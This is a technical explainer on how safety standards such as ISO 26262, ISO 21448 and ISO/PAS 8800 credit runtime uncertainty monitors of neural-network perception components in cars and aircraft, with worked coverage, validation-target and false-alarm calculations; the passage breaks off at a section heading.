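# How safety standards credit runtime uncertainty monitoring of learned components

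## What does it mean for a standard to credit a runtime monitor?

To credit a runtime monitor is to reduce the assessed risk, or the assurance demanded of a component, because the monitor is present. A runtime monitor is a function that checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and signals when the system should not rely on the component. Developers add monitors to the learned components increasingly found in cars, aircraft and robots. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It can give a wrong output even when the hardware and code work as designed. Many monitors use an uncertainty estimate, a number that accompanies an output and should indicate how likely or how large an error is. Safety standards and regulators' guidance set out the evidence a developer needs before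 a monitor can be credited.

Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians that a neural network detects in camera images. One evening, a man in a long hooded coat steps off the kerb, and the network classifies that part of the image as background with a confidence score of 0.98. The car doesn't slow down. Nothing has broken, so the ordinary fault diagnostics raise no alarm, and the high score gives no sign of the error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), warns that developers cannot use raw output scores to detect failures, because networks can be wrong with high confidence.

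A separate monitor might have flagged the image as unlike anything in the training data and triggered a fallback, the action or backup system that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) proposes a monitor of this kind, called a supervisor, which redirects the software to a "safe-track" that contains no machine learning when it detects a novel input. Engineers can build and certify that track by conventional methods.

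A monitor can prevent an accident only if it raises the alarm while the fallback can still act, for example while the car can still stop. The useful measure is therefore detection coverage, the share of the component's hazardous errors that the monitor flags in time. But a fallback can also act too often. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system that relies on simple laser signals and so cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Stopping for every object would be too conservative, since the car would lose much of its usefulness.

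The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system or component is designed to work, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 50 km/h. *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes in the ODD both the range and the distribution of each operating parameter, and uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the component's training data.

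The two boundaries differ. The man in the hooded coat may be inside the ODD, on an ordinary street in permitted weather, and still be out of distribution because the developer collected the training images in summer. A night scene is outside a daytime-only ODD but may be in distribution if the training set included night scenes. Neither boundary separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are dangerous, and they recommend judging monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. Showing that a monitor recognises unfamiliar images therefore does not show that it detects when the network misses a pedestrian.

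### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In EASA's definition, it arises where the training data do not adequately cover the ODD or where the ODD needs refining. The hooded coat is an example, and the developer can reduce the uncertainty by adding winter images to the training set.

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, which EASA traces to sensor noise, errors in data collection and noisy labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes one such case, in which a distant object in fog or low light produces an ambiguous image. If a person and a post produce the same few grey pixels, no number of training images will enable a model to tell them apart from those pixels.

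Real cases are often mixed. A network trained on few foggy images will do worse in fog than the image quality alone explains, and a single uncertainty score does not separate the effect of the fog from that of the training set. The difference affects which fallback is suitable. When the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that the vehicle slow down and move closer, since a better view may be enough to identify it. That works if the object is familiar and the image is blurred. If the training data contained nothing of that kind, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery action that depends on getting a better prediction later, so the car may need to stop.

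### Three meanings of credit

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector adds a monitor and asks an assessor to take it into account. The developer could be asking for any of three things.

It could be for a lower figure for residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. If the network dangerously misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the monitor and fallback together avert nine misses in ten, the developer will claim one dangerous miss in 10,000 hours. Everything then hangs on the nine in ten, and on whether the developer has tested enough to support it. (Usage varies here. In EASA's concept paper, "residual risk" designates the risk left over when an applicant can only partly meet some assurance objectives, which is a gap in the evidence and not a number of accidents per hour.)

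The developer might instead want a lower assurance level for the network. An assurance level sets how rigorously developers must build and check an item. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A, the least demanding, to D; aircraft have development assurance levels (DALs). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the ASIL determines, for example, the testing techniques and documentation an item needs. A developer who asks for a lower level claims that the network needs less proof of its quality because another element backs it up. The developer need not claim that the network errs less often, but the two elements must meet conditions on their independence. Moving the strictest requirements from the network to a simple monitor is attractive because, as *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network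 Supervisors* points out, several techniques mandated by ISO 26262, including source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, do not apply directly to deep learning.

The most modest form of credit is to count the monitor as supporting evidence in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A monitor can strengthen such an argument without an agreed figure for its contribution and without changing any assurance level.

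A standard can accept a monitor as safety evidence without lowering the rigour it requires, and developers who confuse the two can badly misjudge what a document offers. EASA's concept paper says that uncertainty estimates may feed monitoring functions which "contribute to the safety case", but a few pages later it rules out, for now, any reduction of assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent.

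### The precedent from hardware

The idea of giving a detector a numerical reward is much older than the neural networks in question. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 treat hardware faults as random events. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the unit of measurement, the FIT (short for "failures in time"), which is one fault in 10⁹ hours. Against those faults the designer places safety mechanisms, such as test patterns or redundant signals, and works out their diagnostic coverage. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017), which concerns chips for space applications, defines fault coverage as a conditional probability:

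C = P(the system detects the fault, given that a fault exists)

If faults occur at a rate λ and the monitor detects a fraction C of them (its coverage), undetected faults occur at the rate (1 − C) × λ. Better coverage therefore lowers the rate that the designer has to defend.

ISO 26262 grades coverage of a part's relevant random faults as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). The percentages here come from engineers' accounts of Annex D of Part 5, the part on hardware. The public sample of that part's withdrawn first edition (ISO, 2011) labels Annex D "informative", meaning it is guidance, and the annex on hardware metrics "normative", meaning a company must follow it to claim compliance. Chip makers publish tables that match techniques to grades. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References*, for instance, rates a test pattern as high, code protection for digital inputs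 and outputs as medium, and periodic reading of a device's registers as low.

The figures in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) allow a small calculation. They are assumptions for a worked example and do not describe a real car. A computing platform for driver assistance suffers permanent faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10,000 FIT. The uncovered rate is then:

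| Coverage | Share that escapes | Uncovered faults |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 10,000 FIT |
| 60% (low) | 40% | 4,000 FIT |
| 90% (medium) | 10% | 1,000 FIT |
| 99% (high) | 1% | 100 FIT |

The example also includes a more powerful platform that fails ten times as often, paired with a mechanism that covers 99.9% of its faults. The uncovered permanent faults are again 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 FIT. The better detector fully offsets the component's higher failure rate, and developers of learned components would like to compensate for less reliable components in the same way.

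Even a hardware detector can fail. In the same example, the safety mechanism fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If nobody tests or repairs it, the chance that it has already failed after 10,000 hours is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Averaged over many such cars, coverage at that point has fallen from 99% to just under 90%, and the uncovered rate has risen from 100 to about 1,040 FIT. ISO 26262 has a separate latent-fault metric for faults like this, which can go unnoticed in a backup until somebody needs it.

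### Why the scheme does not carry over directly

In the workshops behind *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), automotive practitioners asked whether they could treat a network's misclassifications as "hardware failures" and, if so, whether ISO 26262's numerical targets for hardware would apply. There are good reasons to doubt the analogy.

Hardware faults in different cars are largely unrelated. When a memory cell flips in one car, the same cell in the next car is most likely fine. A network's errors are systematic, meaning that they follow from its design and training. The same image produces the same miss, similar images tend to produce similar misses, and every car with that version of the software shares the weakness. When the weather turns cold, the whole fleet starts encountering people in hooded coats in the same week. An hourly error rate for the detector therefore depends as much on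 the season and the route as on the network.

ISO 26262 already treats conventional software differently from hardware for a similar reason. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reproduces part of the error-handling table from Part 6, which covers software. The table lists how strongly each mechanism is recommended. Graceful degradation is the only mechanism highly recommended for an ASIL C item, and an ASIL D item would also need independent parallel redundancy.

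*VEDLIoT* (2022), on deep learning in connected devices, argues instead that the probabilistic nature of deep learning breaks the assumption, in ISO 26262 and related standards, that software has only systematic faults. This is partly right. Chance governs which images reach the camera, so a developer can estimate how often a network errs under stated conditions. But the chance lies mostly in the traffic and the weather. A fixed network that has missed one person in a hooded coat is likely to miss the next, so a calculation that treats the two misses as independent will be too optimistic.

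A second obstacle is the lack of an agreed list of faults. Coverage is the share of faults that a mechanism detects, so measuring it requires a list of faults to count against. For a chip, engineers can list the standard fault types, such as a wire stuck at one value, inject each one and count how many the mechanism detects. Nobody can list all the ways a network may misread a street. Ferreira and colleagues sort the threats into errors on familiar data, novel objects, shifts in the data and deliberate attacks, but they also report that the literature has no unified names for these threats. EASA expects each applicant to establish its own taxonomy of failures. In practice, developers measure coverage against the errors that turned up in their own test set.

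A monitor's measured coverage can depend heavily on the mix of causes in the test set, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of the misses caused by poor light but only 20% of those caused by unfamiliar clothing. If poor light accounts for 95% of the misses in the test set and clothing for the rest, measured coverage is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%. In a cold month the two causes might contribute equally, and coverage would fall to about 60%. Under the hardware grades, the same monitor would drop from medium to the edge of low.

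Dependent failure, in which the monitor is more likely to fail when the monitored component fails, makes matters worse. The hardware calculation assumed that a platform and its safety mechanism fail for unrelated reasons, but a monitor for a network often uses the network's own internal representation of the image. The National Academies point out that deep networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task requires, so if a new kind of object differs from the known ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, a novelty detector that uses this representation will not register the difference. The network then misidentifies the object and the detector passes it as familiar, both because the representation omits that difference.

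A developer can still measure how often a network and its monitor fail together on data that represent the ODD, and report the result with suitable margins. But there is no accepted way to convert that measurement into the kind of risk figure used for hardware. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analyses is "challenging" and "subject to further investigation".

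### The documents and their standing

ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It leaves out nominal performance, so a camera network that works as built but misses a pedestrian largely falls outside its scope. The car industry therefore needed further documents, and several newer ones address this gap or learned components in general.

The weight of a sentence in a safety standard depends partly on its wording. In ISO 26262, for example, a company that claims compliance must meet each requirement or justify the exception, while notes and examples are only explanatory. A reader also needs to know whether a statement comes from the standard itself. ISO sells ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs each, and much public discussion of them relies on previews or secondhand summaries.

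As of December 2026 the main documents stand as follows.

- ISO 26262, on faults in road-vehicle electronics, contains requirements for companies that claim compliance. The current edition dates from December 2018, and DIN's *ISO/DIS 26262-2*, a project entry at the German standards institute, shows a successor to Part 2 in preparation.
- ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles, first edition, June 2022. It deals with functional insufficiencies, gaps in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. ISO (2022) describes it as an argument framework with guidance on measures, and lists it for revision.
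- ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024. ISO (2024) classes it as a Publicly Available Specification, a form that comes before a full international standard, and lists it for revision too. In March 2026 ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part on general requirements. A technical report applying the specification to automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.
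- UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the current one.
- EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 2* covers machine learning in aviation, where the AI assists people or works in a team with them. EASA (2024) published it in March of that year. It sets out objectives and anticipated ways of meeting them, but the foreword states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".
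- Proposed Issue 03 of the same paper adds advanced automation and further AI techniques. It is a draft, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August.
- Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 is the agency's step towards actual rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published it in November 2025, and it remains a proposal.
- ED-324, also known as ARP6983, will be an industry standard for developing aircraft and ground systems with machine learning. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for publication.

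## How does ISO 21448 count a monitor towards acceptable residual risk?

Under ISO 21448, a monitor is one of several changes a developer can make to a design that is not yet safe enough. The developer can claim a lower residual risk only after testing the vehicle with the monitor in place and showing that hazardous behaviour has become rare enough. The monitor does not lower the required assurance level, because developers assign no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to hazards of this kind, according to a note in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the standard's first version.

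The 2019 version of ISO 21448 was a Publicly Available Specification, mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance in which a human supervises the car. ISO withdrew it in June 2022, when the current edition replaced it. The 2019 text is still the best open guide to the wording of individual clauses, because the free preview of the 2022 edition stops partway through the definitions. The preview does list the main changes: ISO widened the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the model of how hazards arise and added a clause on the operation phase.

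In the 2019 version, only the objectives at the start of each clause are binding. A company claims compliance by listing them and arguing that it has achieved each one. Everything else is guidance, including every passage on detecting trouble and degrading the function. The annexes of the 2022 edition are also only informative.

### The order of the steps

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) reproduces the flowchart from the 2022 edition. For the pedestrian detector, the flowchart would run roughly as follows.

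1. The developer specifies the function and identifies its hazards, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian.
2. If people cannot generally control a hazard, the developer sets an acceptance criterion for the residual risk.
3. The developer looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Here the insufficiency is a network that learned from summer images, and the triggering condition is a man in a hooded winter coat.
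4. If the system's expected response to those conditions is not acceptable, the developer modifies the function and returns to the specification. A monitor enters the design at this step.
5. The developer tests the design against known scenarios and then searches for unknown ones. Too much risk in either group leads back to step 4.
6. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is reasonable, releases the function and watches for new problems in operation.

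The criterion comes before the search for causes, which makes it harder to fit the criterion to whatever the design happens to achieve.

Steps 3 to 5 rely on classifying driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. If the network misses people in hooded coats, encountering one is an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody notices the failure, perhaps on a test drive, and a known unsafe one afterwards. If a monitor reliably slows the car in time, the scenario becomes known and safe. In the 2019 version, ISO asks developers to make the known unsafe group acceptably small, but to shrink the unknown unsafe group only as far as "an acceptable level of effort" allows.

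### The monitor as a design measure

Clause 8 of the 2019 version lists measures a developer can choose from, and several pair a monitor with a fallback. One detects a disturbed sensor and triggers a warning and a degraded mode. Another recognises that the car is leaving its ODD, which ISO explains as "recognition of a known unsupported environmental condition".

In the examples, the response depends on how much the system can still sense. When the system cannot detect the lane clearly, lane-keeping assistance does less. When low sun blinds the camera, the car continues with radar and its other sensors, but the function has less authority over the vehicle. When a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system asks the driver to take over.

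The transition of control to the driver must itself be controllable and must not put the driver at additional risk. Annex E gives an example in which a car on a motorway loses track of the lane boundary, starts to drift and alerts the driver. The driver does not know what the warning means, and the car leaves its lane. The annex also considers a driver who is asleep or has left the seat. A monitor that relies on the driver therefore reduces risk only to the extent that drivers respond effectively to its alarm, and the scope of testing includes whether they can manage the handover.

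The 2022 definitions are more explicit about what an alarm may trigger. ISO defines a fallback as a response by the driver or the automation to carry on driving or to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The response can be triggered by a failure or by the "detection of a functional insufficiency".

The word "known" in the 2019 list matters for learned components. A sensor that recognises heavy rain fits the description easily, because the developer has already decided that heavy rain is unsupported. Novelty detectors fit less easily, because developers build them for conditions that nobody has listed. In a white paper on machine-learning methods for perception, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues that calibrated confidence combined with awareness of out-of-distribution inputs can shrink the space of unknown unsafe scenarios. That is plausible, but to get credit for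 it, a developer would have to test the detector on scenarios not used to build it.

Under ISO's 2019 clause on architecture, designers should also consider limitations that lead a subsystem to report a wrong value with high confidence, because the system may already ignore low-confidence values. The network made this kind of error when it missed the man in the hooded coat.

A check can also cause a missed detection. In an example from the same clause, an algorithm detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. The countermeasure is a separate collision-mitigation system with its own sensing and processing.

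The 2022 edition includes the weaknesses of monitors in its hazard model. Its example is a motorway assistant with a camera that watches for an inattentive driver. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another makes the camera miss the driver's inattention. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. A developer who adds a monitor must therefore look for the conditions that trigger its failures, including any that it shares with the network.

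Annex G of the 2019 version covers the training of machine learning components, but not uncertainty estimates or monitoring during operation. It explains how to collect and label data, why a network may learn coincidental correlations, and why developers should check it on a separately collected dataset. The draft of the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), has about six pages headed "Implications for machine learning" in an informative annex. Fraunhofer IKS (2025) regards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as a foundation that does not fully cover issues specific to AI, a gap that ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill.

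### From acceptance criterion to validation target

An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO allows it to be qualitative or numerical, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour or an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. The 2019 version names two principles that can justify the chosen level of risk. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", means that a new system carries no significantly higher risk than comparable existing ones. Under GAMAB, a developer may accept more risk from one hazard if reductions in others make up for it. ALARP means reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable.

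A validation target turns the criterion into something that tests can measure. The step between them depends on how often hazardous behaviour actually ends in harm, and ISO lets developers take exposure, controllability and severity into account. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road, and they write the chain as a product:

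injury rate = λ × p(behaviour) × p(collision) × p(injury)

Here λ is how often the scenario occurs, p(behaviour) is the chance that the system then behaves hazardously, p(collision) is the chance that this leads to a collision, and p(injury) is the chance that the collision injures someone.

Take some invented figures for a car with a supervising driver. A pedestrian steps into its path once in 10 hours, and the network misses one such pedestrian in 100, which gives one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours. The driver or the pedestrian usually reacts, so only one miss in 100 leads to a collision, and half of the collisions cause an injury. The injury rate is

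0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Suppose the acceptance criterion is 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. The network alone would cause injuries at five times that rate. Dividing the criterion by the last two probabilities gives the highest tolerable rate of dangerous misses, 10⁻⁶ / (0.01 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one in 5,000 hours. If a monitor and an automatic fallback avert nine in ten dangerous misses, the rate of misses falls to one in 10,000 hours and the injury rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half the criterion.

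The developer then has to decide how much driving would demonstrate this. Annex C of the 2019 version assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate were λ₀, the chance of driving for a time τ without any incident would be e^(−λ₀τ). Setting that chance equal to 1 − α, where α is the desired confidence, gives the annex's formula:

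τ = −ln(1 − α) / λ₀

An incident-free test of length τ supports the claim, with confidence α, that the rate is no higher than λ₀. (The annex has "greater than or equal to" here, but the formula makes sense only for an upper limit.) If λ₀ is one miss in 5,000 hours, τ is about 15,000 hours for 95% confidence and about 5,000 hours for 63%.

A car that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true rate is one miss in 10,000 hours, it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 hours without a miss. The annex warns that a developer who sees an early miss may need more than another 15,000 hours to reach the same confidence. ISO allows simulation and experience with similar systems to replace part of the driving.

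The chain of probabilities is also easy to misuse when it includes a monitor. If the fallback is to alert the driver, the developer can count the driver's reaction either among the nine misses averted or in the low probability of a collision, but not in both. The one miss in ten that the monitor doesn't catch may also be unusually dangerous, because fog that makes the monitor fail can hide the pedestrian from the driver too. Werling and colleagues caution that simply multiplying the probabilities can be inaccurate when several of them depend on a common variable, and advise using conservative estimates or splitting the scenario into smaller ones.

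### Where the developer earns the reduction

The nine in ten is an estimate at the design step, where Clause 8 requires the developer to identify measures and estimate their effect on the intended function. The developer must then demonstrate the reduction under Clauses 10 and 11. The binding objective of Clause 10 is to show that the system and its components behave as expected in known hazardous scenarios, and Clause 11 requires evidence that the vehicle meets its validation targets in real-life use. The release review in Clause 12 decides whether to accept the reduction.

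Under ISO 21448, the response to a triggering event is acceptable only if the probability of a hazardous event is below the target and no scenario is systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. ISO's example of such a scenario is a structure that always makes the car brake too hard. By the same reasoning, a monitor that catches nine in ten missed detections but never a missed wheelchair user would fail, even if the fleet met its target.

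One note in Annex B comes close to giving credit for a monitor's design. If an architecture contains independent elements with independent logic, and the developer can show some statistical independence, the evaluation may take that into account and each element may need less validation. The developer must also consider any remaining dependence. ISO suggests using the beta factor from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which estimates the share of failures that affect both elements through a common cause. Even with less testing, the vehicle must still meet the same acceptance criterion.

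Adding the monitor means repeating some tests that the car has already passed. Under the 2019 guidance, developers should analyse which other functions a change affects, run regression tests on those functions, and retest every release against the triggering events that earlier produced potentially hazardous behaviour. They may narrow the scope if they can justify it, but a production release needs complete documentation, including documentation of the parts that did not change.

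For the pedestrian detector, that would mean replaying the misses found earlier, checking that alarms come early enough at every permitted speed, testing the fallback, and counting the alarms on ordinary drives. If the developer later retrains the network, they must repeat much of this work, because the monitor's settings suited the old network.

A developer cannot simply count hours driven before the monitor was added towards the total. According to Annex C, the average distance between unintended behaviours is expected to drop when a developer introduces a new function and to recover as the developer removes the new faults. Developers can use old recordings to work out when the monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how the traffic behind would have reacted to the resulting braking.

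The clause on operation that ISO added in 2022 covers what to observe in the field after release and how to resolve problems. In the flowchart that Adee reproduces, developers ask at this stage whether they have observed a potential safety issue. They can look in the monitor's log, but it contains no alarm for a miss by the learned component that the monitor also overlooked, so they need other signs too, such as sudden braking by drivers. For problems found in the field, Werling and colleagues add the remedy of temporarily switching the function off on certain stretches of road.

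### False alarms as a hazard

A monitor that stops the car for no reason creates a hazard, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Annex B of the 2019 version calculates how rare mistaken braking must be in an automatic emergency braking system, and the 2021 draft contains an example on the same subject.

The system in ISO's example brakes when the estimated probability that an object exists and the estimated probability of hitting it each exceed a threshold, and the time to collision is short. It can brake at up to 0.9 g at speeds between 5 and 80 km/h. The hazardous event is braking for longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

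The annex estimates how often such braking causes harm by modelling two cars travelling one behind the other at the same speed when the front car brakes by mistake. A simulation draws the gap between the cars and the rear driver's reaction time from known distributions, and returns P, the share of false activations that cause a rear-end collision.

The tolerable rate comes from accident statistics. Let N be the number of cars in a country, K the distance each drives in a year, and A the number of rear-end collisions a year in a given speed range. The average distance between collisions is then N × K / A. The aim is that nobody should face a higher risk of a rear-end collision than in a car without the system. This gives the distance that the car must cover, on average, between false activations:

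D = Cₐ × (N × K / A) × P

Cₐ is a safety margin. In an invented example, 40 million cars each drive 12,000 km a year and have 48,000 collisions a year in total, or one per 10 million km. If one in ten false activations ends in a collision and the margin is 2, the system may brake by mistake at most once per 2 million km.

Suppose the pedestrian monitor triggers the same hard braking and raises one false alarm in 100 hours, or about every 5,000 km at 50 km/h. That is 400 times too often. The developer can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then catch fewer real misses. The developer can also limit the strength or duration of the braking, as Annex A proposes, which lowers P but saves fewer pedestrians. The developer must therefore use the threshold and braking force of the car on sale to show both that the monitor catches nine in ten misses and that it meets the false-alarm limit.

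Some false alarms may remain. In a radar example in Annex A, the developer eliminates every known cause of unwanted braking except a moving drinks can, and accepts that one, assuming that such cans very rarely appear in front of a car. Annex B adds that a manufacturer that meets the numerical target must still judge whether a false alarm on a real road calls for countermeasures.

### Breaking the criterion down to components

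The targets so far apply to the whole vehicle, but the team building a monitor needs a target for the monitor itself. Werling and colleagues object that, for cars that drive without constant supervision, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk criterion down into performance that developers can verify on each component, but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". They say the standard only mentions the essential statistical methods, which are stochastic simulation (running many random variants of a scenario) and sensitivity analysis (finding which inputs affect the result most). They add that ISO/PAS 8800 does not solve the problem, because it assumes that somebody has already done the breakdown.

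When a driver supervises a lane-keeping system, the manufacturer can check its failure rate by driving. A simple limiter can prevent violent steering and the driver can correct milder errors, so the remaining target might be one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours. Without a supervising driver, the tolerable rate is far lower and direct testing would take a large fleet many years, so the evidence has to come from the components.

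The objection seems fair for monitors. In the worked example, the vehicle could have no more than one dangerous miss in 5,000 hours. A network that misses one pedestrian in 100 would need a monitor and fallback that avert at least 80% of those misses, while a network twice as good would need only 60%. The 2019 text has no guidance on how to divide the required risk reduction between the network and the monitor with its fallback. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) lists much the same problem among its open questions: how developers should derive threshold values for the metrics of a machine-learning function.

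The 2019 version of ISO 21448 supports a partial reply, since it calls its collection of methods non-exhaustive and allows equivalent ones. A developer who supplies a method of breaking down the criterion is therefore using the standard as its committee intended, and Werling and colleagues present their framework as fulfilling and complementing the existing standards. This reply helps less when a developer and an assessor disagree about the method, because no clause settles the disagreement.

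Their own solution starts from the rate at which human drivers cause severe or fatal injuries. In an illustration with made-up statistics, that rate is 150 injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system must stay below it by a chosen margin. The developer then estimates from data how often each component fails in each hazardous scenario, and simulates how those failures combine.

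In one example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating the same figure by testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, roughly 100 times as many encounters.

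Nearly all of that gain depends on independence, which they assume only for a first analysis and justify by the use of a camera, a lidar and a radar. The assumption is much harder to justify for a monitor that reads the same camera image as the network. Even with three different sensors, if one encounter in 10,000 took place in conditions that made all of them fail, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, and there would be a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters included no such case.

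## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require of uncertainty estimates and monitors?

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer of a learned component to define sufficient measures against its errors and to argue that those measures work. A runtime monitor can be one of them, but the developer may rely on better training or redundant components instead. A developer who uses a monitor is responsible for showing how much risk it removes. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI has so many uses in vehicles, and changes so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI elements of a particular project.

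The free preview of the specification contains this introduction and a list of contents, but not the clauses. The best openly available source for the binding requirements is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins researches safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for the specification. The use case lists many of the specification's "shall" statements but does not cover every requirement.

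### Output insufficiencies

ISO's public scope statement covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. It does not define "output insufficiencies", but in context the term appears to mean outputs that are not good enough for safety even though the hardware works and nobody has made an ordinary programming mistake. An example is the pedestrian detector classifying a man in a hooded coat as background. A memory fault that corrupts the image is a random hardware error, and a programming mistake that swaps two image channels is a systematic error.

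ISO/PAS 8800 traces faulty outputs back through a chain of causes. In an example from UL, an incomplete data specification leaves one kind of animal out of the training set. The network later misses that animal on the road, and the car may hit it. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, a term the specification takes from ISO 21448. A monitor acts late in this chain. It may stop the faulty output from controlling the car, but it does not fix the gap in the training data.

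ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI elements and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, where safety does not depend on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 also adds a lifecycle for AI safety, a method for deriving requirements, and guidance on data, testing and operation.

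According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to "the use of AI as a safety mechanism", so a novelty detector that is itself a neural network needs its own requirements and evidence, just like the network it monitors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models, while ISO 26262 still governs conventional components, even those inside an AI system. A simple monitor without AI, such as a rule that rejects dark images, would therefore fall under ISO 26262.

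### Requirements and thresholds

Clause 9 covers refining the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system. According to Hawkins, the developer must trace each refined requirement either to an external input, such as an allocated safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. For example, a requirement to flag people in unfamiliar clothing would trace to the lack of winter images in the training set. The developer must also justify the refined requirements as reasonable and identify any that support safety measures during operation.

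The same clause also requires the developer to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of its input space (the range of inputs it may receive). These reports give vehicle designers a reason to add monitors. For example, if the pedestrian detector works only above a certain light level, the vehicle team knows that it needs other protection in the dark, such as a light sensor that switches the function off.

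More detailed material follows for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Clause 9.5.2, about three pages long, is headed "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". "Uncertainty" here need not refer to a network's runtime estimate. For example, a developer who is uncertain whether the training data suffice can set a stricter requirement on the data without requiring such an estimate. None of the requirements that Hawkins lists obliges a network to produce an uncertainty estimate.

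Clause 9.5.4 is about limiting how often output insufficiencies occur. Whether a monitor helps with this depends on where the developer draws the boundary of the AI system. A monitor inside the boundary can withhold wrong outputs before they leave the system, so fewer are counted, but the rest of the vehicle must then cope with missing outputs. If the monitor is outside, the AI system produces as many wrong outputs as before, and the monitor only limits their consequences. A developer can therefore reduce the AI system's count of wrong outputs by moving the boundary, without making the car any safer.

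Clause 9.5.5 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" in about one page, and an informative annex lists typical performance metrics. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the recommended inputs for deriving requirements. These inputs include the allocated safety requirements, the definition of the input space, properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. Developers have to use these inputs to choose a threshold themselves and defend it.

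### Design measures and the evidence for them

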